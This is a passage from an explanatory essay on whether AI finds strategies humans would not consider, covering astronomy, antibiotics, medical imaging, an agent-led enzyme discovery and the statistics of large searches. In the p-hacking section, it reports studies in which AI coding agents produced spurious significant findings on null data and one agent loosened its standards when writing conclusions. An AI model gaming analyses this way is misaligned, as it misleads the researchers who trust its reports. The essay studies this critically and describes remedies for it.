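# Can AI find strategies that humans would never consider?

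## What counts as a strategy that humans would never consider?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems search through data or possible actions in quantities that no group of people could manage, and some of what they find surprises leading experts in the subject. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of such surprises from the work of more than 100 researchers. The surprises include designs for quantum-optics experiments that had seemed impossible, and game programs that dropped strategies experts had long taught.

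People often describe AI's findings as things no human would ever have considered. This can mean a pattern that nobody had time to look for, a move that every teacher forbids, or perhaps a plan that would make no sense to an expert even after a second reading.

### The basic terms

A *pattern* is a regularity in data that helps predict something. If buses run late on days when many passengers carry umbrellas, the umbrellas help predict the delay, although rain causes both. A *strategy*, which machine learning researchers call a policy, is a rule or plan for what to do in each situation, such as taking the bus on dry days and walking to the train when it rains. Knowing a pattern is not the same as having a good strategy, since reducing the number of umbrellas would not make the buses faster.

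The *objective* is the score that developers build or train a system to raise. A navigation app scores routes by the minutes they take, so it ranks a fast road past a rubbish tip above a slower one along a river. The *search space* is the set of all candidate answers or actions that a system could in principle examine. Ten errands can be done in 3,628,800 different orders, and twenty in more than two billion billion. *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's account of its program for the board game Go, puts the number of possible board positions at 10^170. No computer could check them one at a time, so a program needs a way to guess which parts of the space are worth examining.

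One way to acquire such guesses is *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to a higher score become more likely. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug, which gains points for moving the mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it. Nobody has to specify the best way to move the arm, so the method can produce a strategy that the designers did not have in mind.

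A *language model* is a model trained to predict text, usually with further training by reinforcement learning. A phone keyboard does the same task when it suggests words. A *general AI* is a system that can plan and act across most fields, not just in one game or task. It could plan a journey, file a tax return and work out why a boiler keeps failing, whereas a navigation app could only help with the journey.

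A system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates this with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Formal definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly use people as the measure. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing systems on ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and comparing the scores with those of adults who have finished secondary school.

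People disagree about whether any AI system has reached general intelligence. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both suggested that general AI had arrived with the model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objects that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. This dispute has limited bearing on whether AI can find strategies that humans would never consider, because a system could match an educated adult in every faculty, and so count as general, without ever having an idea that such an adult couldn't have. Ideas of that kind would have to come from something more, such as a much larger search or a different starting point.

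Three questions are often confused here. The first is whether machines have found things that people missed, which can be answered by going through the record case by case. The second is whether a general AI would propose actions outside human imagination. No record can settle that, because it takes an argument to get from a board game to a hospital or a government. The third is whether people should act on such proposals, which depends on the likely benefits and harms and on what anyone can check beforehand. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the others. For example, a program may find a comet that every astronomer missed without proposing any action, and a wholly original plan may still be terrible.

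### Four grades of surprise

The strategies AI finds also differ in how far they are from what people would have found on their own. We can sort them into four grades, with an example of each from an imaginary bakery.

A program that searches thirty years of a bakery's till receipts might find that rye bread sells out whenever the next town holds its cattle market. The baker would immediately see why. This pattern was *overlooked*, meaning that people would have recognised it but had no time to look for it.

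Every apprentice at the bakery learns not to open the oven in the first ten minutes. The program recommends opening it at minute four, and the crust improves. Bakers knew of this option but rejected it out of habit or because they were taught to, so the strategy counts as *dismissed*.

An option is *unthought-of* if it is new to everyone but experts can judge it once they see it. For example, a program might recommend baking loaves in touching pairs and pulling them apart halfway through, which nobody had thought of. An experienced baker could reason that the torn sides would let out steam after the outer crust had set, and form a fair opinion of whether this would help.

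Finally the program produces a recipe in which the flour is left overnight in the dark at exactly 31 degrees, beside a tray of a particular salt. The baker reads every line and expects an ordinary loaf or a worse one, but the bread keeps for a month. This option is *unrecognisable*, meaning that experts would not expect it to work even after seeing it in full. The idea comes from *strong uncontainability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, which gives the example of a tenth-century reader with the blueprint of an air conditioner. That reader lacks background knowledge about the world, which a clearer drawing would not supply.

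Strictly, "never consider" doesn't describe the first two examples, because the bakers had considered opening the oven and would have welcomed the fact about rye. Only the touching loaves and the salted flour might be strategies that humans would never consider. To tell those two apart, researchers can show experts the complete plan and have them predict the result before anyone tries it, since a plan that has worked soon looks sensible. Burnell and colleagues note a related difficulty in measuring creativity, which is that judgements of quality are subjective, especially when an output has entirely novel features.

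A grade describes an option's standing with a particular group of people at a particular time, not how good the option is. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a move in one Go opening that became increasingly popular among professionals in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, singled it out as poor, and it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. A program that recommended the move in 1990 would have surprised nobody, but the same recommendation ten years later would have gone against prevailing opinion.

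### "Never" as a probability

People who say "never" seldom mean a probability of zero. The professional Go player Fan Hui writes on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would ever have played Move 37, which a program played in 2016. In the next sentence, he says the program calculated the chance of a player selecting it as one in ten thousand. Google DeepMind gives the same odds for a move that Lee Sedol, the program's human opponent, played two games later.

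How often should something that rare turn up? Let p be the chance that a single choice is the move in question, and n the number of independent choices. The chance that one choice is something else is 1 − p, and the chance that all n of them are something else is (1 − p)^n. So the chance that somebody makes the move at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in 10,000 and n at 10,000, the chance that the move appears at least once is 63%. It is below 100% because some batches of 10,000 choices will contain the move two or three times and others not at all. With 30,000 choices, the chance rises to 95%.

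The n is the number of choices people make in the same situation. Every game of Go starts from the same position, but a position forty moves in may arise only once in history, as may a particular kind of banking crisis. If a situation arises only once, a choice that people would make one time in 10,000 will almost certainly not be made.

We can also split p into the chance that an option occurs to somebody and the chance that they then think it worth trying. Opening the oven early occurs to every apprentice, but almost none of them will do it. Touching loaves are unlikely to occur to a baker, but one who had the idea might well try it. The salted flour recipe is unlikely to occur to anyone, and somebody who hit on it by luck would throw it away. The rye pattern was not improbable in either sense, but n was close to zero because nobody had gone through the receipts.

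*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people were paid to choose ten moves through a network of links worth positive or negative points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, because they led to links worth 400 points each. In the groups that contained only humans, one person out of 600 discovered this strategy, and four others then learned it from that person. Brinkmann and colleagues call strategies of this type "practically inconceivable", but they add that the discovery was "exceedingly rare" for people rather than impossible. The 600 attempts were also not independent, because four-fifths of the participants had first watched and copied a player from the previous round.

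### Shared blind spots

Copying makes it less likely that anyone in a community will try a rare strategy. Suppose 10,000 Go players are split evenly among 100 masters, and each plays exactly what their master teaches. Their 10,000 choices are equivalent to only 100 independent ones. If each independent choice has a probability p = 1/10,000 of being a particular strategy, the chance that anyone plays it is 1 − (1 − p)^100, or about 1%.

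Each player still has a one-in-10,000 chance of making the move, and the average number of players who make it is still one. But the successes are now clustered. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred nobody makes the move, and the other time a whole school of a hundred players does. If the same people had learned separately, the chance that at least one of them would find it would have been better than even. A community can therefore share a blind spot that none of its members would have alone.

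Even slight imitation can greatly reduce the number of independent choices. Statisticians estimate that k partly dependent opinions are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones, where φ is the average correlation between pairs, from 0 for independence to 1 for perfect agreement. A correlation of about 0.01 is enough to make 10,000 choices worth only 100 independent ones. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical study of how groups of unreliable problem-solvers become reliable, puts a committee of a thousand at about ten independent voters when the correlation is 0.1. The formula is only a rough guide to the chance of at least one success, because it was made for averages and votes, and different patterns of copying can produce the same average correlation but somewhat different chances of a discovery.

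Teaching can also lower p itself. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes a classic experiment in which people had to measure out a quantity of water with jugs of known size. One simple method solved all five introductory problems. The next problem looked similar but needed a different method, and many participants said it couldn't be solved. A control group that had not seen the introductory problems solved it easily. This is called the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

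Not all teaching narrows people's search in this way. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, gave preschool children a toy with four hidden functions. When an adult demonstrated one function and announced that this was how the toy could be played with, the children went on to try 4.4 kinds of action on average, compared with between 5.8 and 6.2 in the three comparison groups. One of those groups heard the same announcement, but only after the child had found a function unaided. The study tested young children in groups of 32, so the result does not carry over directly to adult experts, but it suggests that being shown an answer narrows the search more than being told that one's own answer is right.

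In Go, there are roughly 16,400 ways to place the first two stones, counting rotated and mirrored boards as one. Beheim found 256 of them in 118,348 human professional games played between 1600 and 2024. Eight accounted for 90% of the games, and the overall diversity was equivalent to about 11 openings played equally often. Diversity peaked in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now, and the largest playing populations had the lowest diversity on record. Beheim links the decline to a shift from many small communities of players to a few very large ones.

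None of this proves that Go players had a blind spot, since most of the untried openings may be bad and eleven good ones may be enough. But the players' unanimity is poor evidence that they didn't have one. If a move never appears in 10,000 independent choices, its chance of being chosen each time is probably below 3 in 10,000. If those choices carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the chance could be as high as 3 in 100. In that case, the fact that nobody plays a move is a weak reason to believe that nobody would, and an even weaker reason to believe that it wouldn't work.

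Language models can also share one another's errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about two independent judges. By the same calculation, a panel of any size with that correlation would be worth at most about 2.6.

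## What have machines found in large datasets that people had missed?

Telescopes and DNA sequencers often record far more data than astronomers and biologists can read. Most of what AI has found in these archives had been overlooked because nobody could go through all the data. A few finds are stranger, including a signal in medical X-rays that specialists cannot see.

### Odd shapes in the Hubble archive

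Pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope now go back 35 years. Astronomers usually find the rare objects in them by browsing or by luck, and sometimes ask volunteers to mark any galaxy that looks odd. In *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts*, O’Ryan and Gómez (2025) used AnomalyMatch, a program they built, to search almost 100 million small images cut from the archive, each 150 pixels square. The program scored every image in two and a half days. A person looking at one image a second, eight hours a day, would need about 3,460 working days to see them all.

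O'Ryan and Gómez had very few training examples. They first looked for edge-on protoplanetary disks. These disks of planet-forming dust around young stars look like hamburgers or butterflies from the side, and the largest samples in the literature contain no more than 25. O'Ryan and Gómez started with three pictures of such disks and 128 pictures of ordinary galaxies, star fields and camera faults. The rest of the archive had no labels.

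An ordinary image classifier would learn little from three examples, so AnomalyMatch also learns from unlabelled images. It alters an image slightly and estimates whether it shows an anomaly. If the estimate is confident, the program treats it as a label. It then distorts the same image heavily and trains itself to give that version the same label, so that it learns to recognise a galaxy despite changes in the picture. The program also repeats the few known anomalies many times during training, because they would otherwise have too little influence among the many ordinary images.

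The other source of information was expert feedback. After each round of training, the program displayed the images it had scored highest. An astronomer marked them as interesting or ordinary, and the program trained again with these labels added. Dense star fields, for example, can blur into what looks like one large object, so the astronomers labelled them as ordinary. The labelled set grew from 131 images to 1,400, of which 375 showed anomalies.

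This feedback changed the purpose of the search. Many high-scoring images showed other rare things, such as merging galaxies and gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends light from an object behind them into an arc). O'Ryan and Gómez decided these were worth finding, so they labelled them as anomalies too. The finished program found hundreds of mergers but no new protoplanetary disks.

The two astronomers then inspected the 5,000 images with the highest scores, about one in every 20,000. The catalogue often listed the same galaxy several times, so the 5,000 images showed only 1,339 different objects. O'Ryan classified each object by its shape and searched the literature for papers about anything at its position in the sky. He judged 163 of the objects to be ordinary, leaving 1,176 anomalies.

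News reports give higher figures. ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026) gives more than 1,300 true anomalies, a total that seems to include the ordinary objects. The paper itself reports that 811 of the 1,339 objects do not appear in the literature, but its breakdown by type gives slightly different totals and suggests about 750 new finds once the ordinary objects are left out. The new finds include 417 mergers and 86 possible gravitational lenses. Nobody has yet modelled the possible lenses or made follow-up observations, and some may be spiral arms, which can look like arcs.

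O'Ryan and Gómez also looked at which pixels had raised the scores. These were the arc in a gravitational lens and, in a merger, the long tails that the galaxies pull out of each other. One false alarm was a galaxy with a loosely wound spiral arm, which resembles such a tail. So the program relied on much the same features as an astronomer would.

The program could also find objects slightly different from its training examples. The training set contained no lensed quasars, which are very bright galactic centres that a gravitational lens makes appear as several points of light. The program gave one a high score in its first rounds, and found four more after the astronomers added that one to the training set. All five were already in the literature, so they are evidence that the method works, not new discoveries. O'Ryan and Gómez acknowledge that the program would probably miss anomalies whose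 shapes differ fundamentally from those it trained on.

Astronomers had overlooked nearly everything on the list, but they could usually identify an object once they saw its image. O'Ryan couldn't classify 43 of the objects, and there is no literature on them. Many may be jellyfish galaxies, a known type that trails streamers of gas, although they lie outside the dense clusters where astronomers expect to find that type. Others may not be galaxies. If any of the 43 turns out to be a new type of object, it would be something nobody had thought of, but none has yet been identified as one.

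### Screening molecules for an antibiotic

AnomalyMatch ranked images by how they looked, and chemists can similarly rank untested molecules by what a model predicts they will do. The best-known example is halicin, an antibiotic candidate that Stokes and colleagues reported in 2020. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, they trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design* gives the starting collection as 2,560 compounds, of which 120 were positive, so testing without a model had a hit rate of about one in 21.

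The network treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, and passes information along the bonds. After several rounds, the description of each part of the molecule includes information about its surroundings. The network combines these descriptions into one score for the whole molecule. Chemists don't have to decide in advance which features make a good antibiotic, and the network can score molecules that nobody has tested.

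Halicin was an existing compound from a library of 6,111 that researchers keep for finding new uses for old drugs. It was originally developed to block an enzyme called c-Jun N-terminal kinase. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* describes a separate screen of 107 million compounds, which yielded eight other antibacterial molecules. Accounts of the discovery often conflate the two searches. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics*, for instance, credits halicin to a screen of more than 100 million molecules.

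The size of the library affects how impressive the find is. The collection of 6,111 compounds was only about 2.4 times as large as the one the team had already tested, so a laboratory could have found halicin by testing every compound in it. The larger library was about 42,000 times the size of the tested collection. No laboratory could have tested all of it, and the eight compounds found there would probably have been missed without some kind of model.

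Laboratory tests then supported the prediction for halicin. Bacteria maintain a difference in acidity across their membranes that helps power the cell. Halicin makes this difference collapse, while conventional antibiotics work in other ways. Halicin also worked in mice infected with *Clostridium difficile* or with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists every standard drug. It was much less effective against drug-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, according to *In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans*. That later study tested halicin in infected worms, which doesn't show that it would work in patients.

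Reviews stress that halicin's structure is unlike that of known antibiotics, but *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that two older drugs, nitrofurantoin and metronidazole, also have a nitro group attached to a ring of five atoms. A chemist who saw halicin's structure might therefore have thought it worth a quick test. Nobody seems to have thought of using halicin as an antibiotic before, but the idea was easy to judge, because adding the compound to a dish of bacteria would have shown that it kills them.

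Two of the eight molecules from the larger screen were potent against a wide range of bacteria and overcame several common forms of resistance. But screening can only find molecules already in the library. Newer systems work on what *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* calls the inverse problem, in which the chemist specifies the desired activity and the system generates a molecule to match. That molecule may be one that nobody has ever made, so these designs have a better claim than halicin to being something no human had thought of. However, a chemist has to work out how to make the molecule before anyone can test it.

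Predictions tend to be least reliable for the most novel molecules. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* notes that older prediction methods often fail on structurally new compounds, the ones most needed against resistant bacteria. AnomalyMatch has the same limitation with unfamiliar shapes. A model trained on known examples predicts well for similar cases, some of which will be new to people. A high score for something unlike any of those examples is less trustworthy, and in antibiotic research the only way to check it is to run the experiment.

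### Race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) shows that AI models can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, including chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms. Specialists who study the same images can't tell, but researchers can easily check the models' predictions against what the patients reported.

The result was surprising partly because racial categories are imprecise, so there was little reason to expect them to show up in a chest X-ray. The models may be detecting a bodily difference that anatomists have missed. Or they may be detecting a *confounder*, something else that happens to be more common in one group of patients than in another.

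Suppose a disease that thickens the wall of the heart affects 60% of patients in one racial group and 30% in another, and a hospital sees equal numbers of both. A model that guesses the first group when the wall is thick and the second when it isn't will be right 65% of the time. It has learned to detect the disease and nothing about race, so at a second hospital, where the disease is equally common in both groups, it will be right only half the time.

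This kind of drop between hospitals is therefore a clue to what a model has learned. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* applied the idea to ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted patients' age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. That makes sense, because hearts change with age and differ between the sexes in ways doctors have measured. The predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other institutions. The researchers concluded that the models were using known confounders as a shortcut to predict race.

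The ultrasound study suggests that an invisible signal may consist of ordinary facts, but it doesn't settle whether this is true of X-rays, where the predictions were much better. Of the finds in this group, the X-ray signal currently comes closest to being unrecognisable, because specialists can examine the whole image and still would not expect it to reveal a patient's race. If confounders turn out to explain the signal, it will count as overlooked, because it will have been a mixture of familiar medical differences that nobody had thought to combine.

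### Getting a hypothesis out of a black box

People can sometimes turn a hidden signal into something they can state and test. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, did this with North Carolina judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained an algorithm to predict the judge's decision from only the pixels of each defendant's mug shot. Much about these decisions is unpredictable, but the mug shot alone accounted for up to half of the part that could be predicted.

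From this, Ludwig and Mullainathan knew that something in the face was related to the decisions, but not what it was. To find out, they used a second kind of model, which produces realistic pictures of people who don't exist. For any such face, the first algorithm can calculate which small changes would raise the predicted chance of jail and which would lower it. Making those changes a little at a time produces a pair of similar faces with very different predictions. They showed faces made this way to volunteers and asked them to work out the difference.

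Bocconi University's *when well groomed face keeps you out jail* reports that more than 30% of participants identified the feature as being well groomed. The procedure also revealed a second feature, having a heavy face. Both are related to the judges' decisions even after allowing for demographic characteristics, such as race, and for the facial traits that psychologists had already studied.

Ludwig and Mullainathan report that neither ordinary people nor experts already knew of the features, even tacitly. Checking this was valuable because "well groomed" sounds obvious as soon as somebody says it, and the researchers anticipated the objection that everyone knows it helps to look tidy in front of a judge.

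The finding describes what judges do and doesn't recommend anything. Grooming might help predict the decision without influencing it, just as umbrellas help predict a late bus. If so, a haircut would not change the decision. Finding out would take a different kind of study. The method also depends on people being able to see the difference between two pictures. People are very good at reading faces, but a pair of X-rays altered in the same way might look identical to a radiologist, who would then have no hypothesis to state.

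### AI agents in the DNA databases

In the earlier cases, people decided what to measure and the model produced a score. An AI agent, a language model that plans and carries out a task in many steps, can make some of the choices in between. On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists asked the agents to search public DNA databases for interesting and uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction.

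About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, an average of about six minutes of agent time per enzyme. They picked out roughly 3,500 candidate systems, narrowed those to 20 and wrote a detailed report on each. One agent was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme when it noticed a sequence that repeated at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

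Other researchers had already identified the enzyme in a very large virus that infects bacteria. The new claim was about its surroundings, the long row of repeats and a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function. Anthropic named the whole arrangement ART. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool.

Human scientists then tested the find. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they first checked data from an experiment another group had published in 2022, and saw that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules during infection. They also put the repeats into *E. coli*, which produced small RNAs too. They have not shown that the enzyme copies these RNAs into DNA or that the system can edit genes, and nobody yet knows what the system does for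 the virus.

Outside biologists disagreed about how significant this was. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own announcement. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a more critical article in MIT Technology Review, which cites a biologist's widely shared objection that odd clusters of genes and repeats are often easy to find, and that the real discovery is working out what they do. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says that an agent using its own judgement about what is interesting is a real change from analysing a dataset on request, but that most of the work comes after an interesting pattern has been found.

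Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the find matched his team's own work, which they had been sharing with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He told elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that his group had identified the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published them. Mestre also rejects the comparison with CRISPR, and he thinks the systems are retrons, a known type of reverse transcriptase that makes DNA from an RNA template.

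Mestre had given Claude drafts of his thesis and other private material. He offers two explanations for the match but says he can't prove either. Information about his work may have reached the model through its training or, as he thinks more likely, Anthropic's scientists may have guided the search with more prior knowledge than the company's talk of autonomous discovery implies. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, which draws on The New York Times, Anthropic said that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them.

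These statements are compatible with Mestre's claim to have been first, because a search of the literature could not have turned up unpublished results. They conflict only with the idea that his files reached the model. Mestre adds that his group found the RNA molecules by analysing the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic used. But the data were public, and two groups interested in this enzyme could easily have found the molecules independently. As for human guidance, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that Anthropic's paper has six authors, four of whom are senior molecular biologists. They could have steered the agents towards a good find, but their expertise doesn't show that they did.

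The dispute is mostly about credit and how independently the agents worked. It has little bearing on whether humans could have made the discovery themselves. Biologists understood the pattern as soon as they saw it, and if Mestre is right, a human team had found it four years earlier. Even if the agents had no help, ART was something most of the field had overlooked but could have imagined.

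## How can a real finding be told from a coincidence?

An astronomer can check a find from AnomalyMatch by looking at the image, and a chemist can check halicin by adding it to a dish of bacteria. Many patterns can't be checked so quickly. If a program reports that people who buy candles on Tuesdays tend to repay their loans, the only evidence may be the records where it found the pattern. The more patterns the program tests against those records, the more will fit by chance.

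### The arithmetic of a large search

Suppose a program tests 100,000 candidate patterns, of which 100 are real. The test has a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance that a false pattern passes, and a power of 80%, the chance that a real one does. On average, 80 of the real patterns will pass, but so will 999 of the other 99,900. Only about 7% of the 1,079 patterns that pass will be real.

The test itself is sound. If an expert had first narrowed the list to 1,000 candidates that included the same 100 real patterns, the test would have produced 9 false hits alongside the 80 true ones, and 90% of the hits would have been real. Experts' hunches miss some real patterns, but they also rule out many false ones. A program that tries everything lacks this filter, so it needs a stricter test.

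The simplest way is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false hit below 5%, each of the 100,000 patterns has to pass a test that a meaningless pattern would pass only one time in two million. That removes nearly all the false hits, but it also removes most of the real ones. The power falls from 80% to about 4%, so the program would report about four of the 100 real patterns, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve, the test looks for an effect in one direction and the real patterns are all equally strong.

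Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict rule in 1995. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of hits that are false. Each pattern has a p-value, which is the chance that a pattern with nothing behind it would look at least as strong. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises down the list. To keep the false discovery rate below 10% in this example, the limit is one in a million for the first pattern, two in a million for the second, and so on. The researcher accepts the last pattern within its limit and every pattern above it. Under the same assumptions, this gives about 19 hits, of which 17 are real.

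A chemist who plans to test all 19 in the laboratory can easily tolerate two false positives, but someone who plans to act on every hit immediately might prefer the four that pass the Bonferroni correction.

### Searches that nobody counts

Both corrections depend on knowing how many tests there were. A researcher who tries 20 independent analyses of meaningless data, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result. Reporting only the significant result is a form of *p-hacking*, or adjusting an analysis until it reaches statistical significance. Researchers usually guard against this by preregistering, which means committing to a hypothesis and a method before they collect data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration works poorly when the research instrument is a language model,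 because anyone can run the model before registering a plan.

AI agents can also p-hack on their own. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a single analysis chosen in advance would have produced one 5% of the time. Some agents corrected for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't solve the problem because the data had also influenced which analyses they chose to try.

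Gunsilius and colleagues propose a remedy that works because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. They rerun the agent on random parts of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. If it picks that analysis twice as often when the result looks favourable as it does overall, they double the reported p-value, so 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

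Agents don't always behave this way. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes two agents that were told to look for the defensible result closest to a given hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, both within the margin of error. One agent did relax its standards when writing its conclusions. An open request for something interesting may be more dangerous than a leading question, since it leaves more analyses to choose from.

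Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, had two agents analyse the same American health survey. They asked one to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported a p-value of 0.0006 and the second 0.855. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent had found a method too imprecise to detect such a small effect. Its margin of error included the first agent's estimate.

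### The best of many looks better than it is

Even when each estimate is unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose a program estimates the values of 1,000 strategies that are all worth zero, and its errors have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of one. The highest estimate will be the one with the largest upward error, and on average it will be about 3.2. With a million strategies, it will be about 4.9.

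*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the winner, the option with the highest estimate, has an estimate that is on average at least as high as its true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The truly best option's estimate is correct on average, and that option is worth at least as much as the winner.

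The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of options. With a million strategies, halving the error in the estimates would reduce the exaggeration from 4.9 to 2.4, while discarding all but 1,000 strategies would reduce it only to 3.2. The exaggeration is smaller when the options differ in true value. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.85 when all three are worth the same. Smith and Winkler (2007) originally published 0.22 for the first case and corrected it after a reader found an error in their simulation.

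A program that picks the option with the highest estimate may still be making the best available choice. However, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, explains that the expected payoff is too optimistic. The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average value of similar options, and to pull unreliable estimates further. Suppose strategies of some kind are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of one. An estimate of 3 with a typical error of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 6 with a typical error of 3 shrinks to 0.6, so the strategy that first ranked higher now ranks second. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the starting assumptions. That is hardest for a truly new strategy, because there may be no similar options to compare it with.

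### Patterns that every large dataset contains

The string 01100110 has no three equal digits that are evenly spaced. Adding a ninth digit always creates such a trio, because a 0 matches the zeros in positions 1 and 5, and a 1 matches the ones in positions 3 and 6. All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain such a trio. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to longer evenly spaced sequences and more symbols, as long as the string is long enough.

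*The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) uses this theorem and a related one by Frank Ramsey to answer a 2008 *Wired* essay, which argued that correlations in huge databases could replace scientific theories. Anyone who searches a long enough record for an event that recurs at regular intervals will find one, even if the record came from coin tosses.

They also argue that most correlations are spurious, meaning that they also appear in a randomly generated database. A file that contains a pattern can usually be compressed, but very few possible files can be compressed by much. The chance that a random string of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6% is less than one in 10^82. So nearly all possible large databases are random, even though the theorems guarantee that they contain regularities.

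This proves that a regularity in a large dataset is not, in itself, evidence of a cause or a reason to expect the regularity to continue. It doesn't prove that any particular pattern is meaningless, or even that most patterns in real archives are. Hospital records and pictures of galaxies are not random draws from all possible files, and ordinary files often compress well because they have structure. The theorems may also guarantee a long pattern only in an enormous dataset, so a long pattern in a modest one may need another explanation. Calude and Longo say they are not criticising data mining as such, and that it can enrich the scientific method but not replace it.

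### When the pattern is real but the cue is wrong

A model can also learn a pattern that holds in its training data only by accident. Relying on such a pattern is called *shortcut learning*, and it stops working when conditions change. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an example involving 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health and from a network in Indiana.

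Researchers trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. On new images from the same two hospitals, it gave a patient with pneumonia a higher score than a patient without it 93% of the time. On images from Indiana, this fell to 82%. Ranking patients only by hospital would have scored 86% on the combined images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Another model identified which of these two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough to identify the hospital.

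Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the drop there could have had other causes. To check, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was spread between the two hospitals. When both had a rate of 5%, the model scored about 74% on new images from those hospitals and 73% in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, which strongly linked the disease to one hospital, the model's score rose to 90% on new images from those hospitals and fell to 64% in Indiana.

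Correcting for multiple tests would not have helped, because the hospital really did predict pneumonia in those records.

### Google Flu Trends

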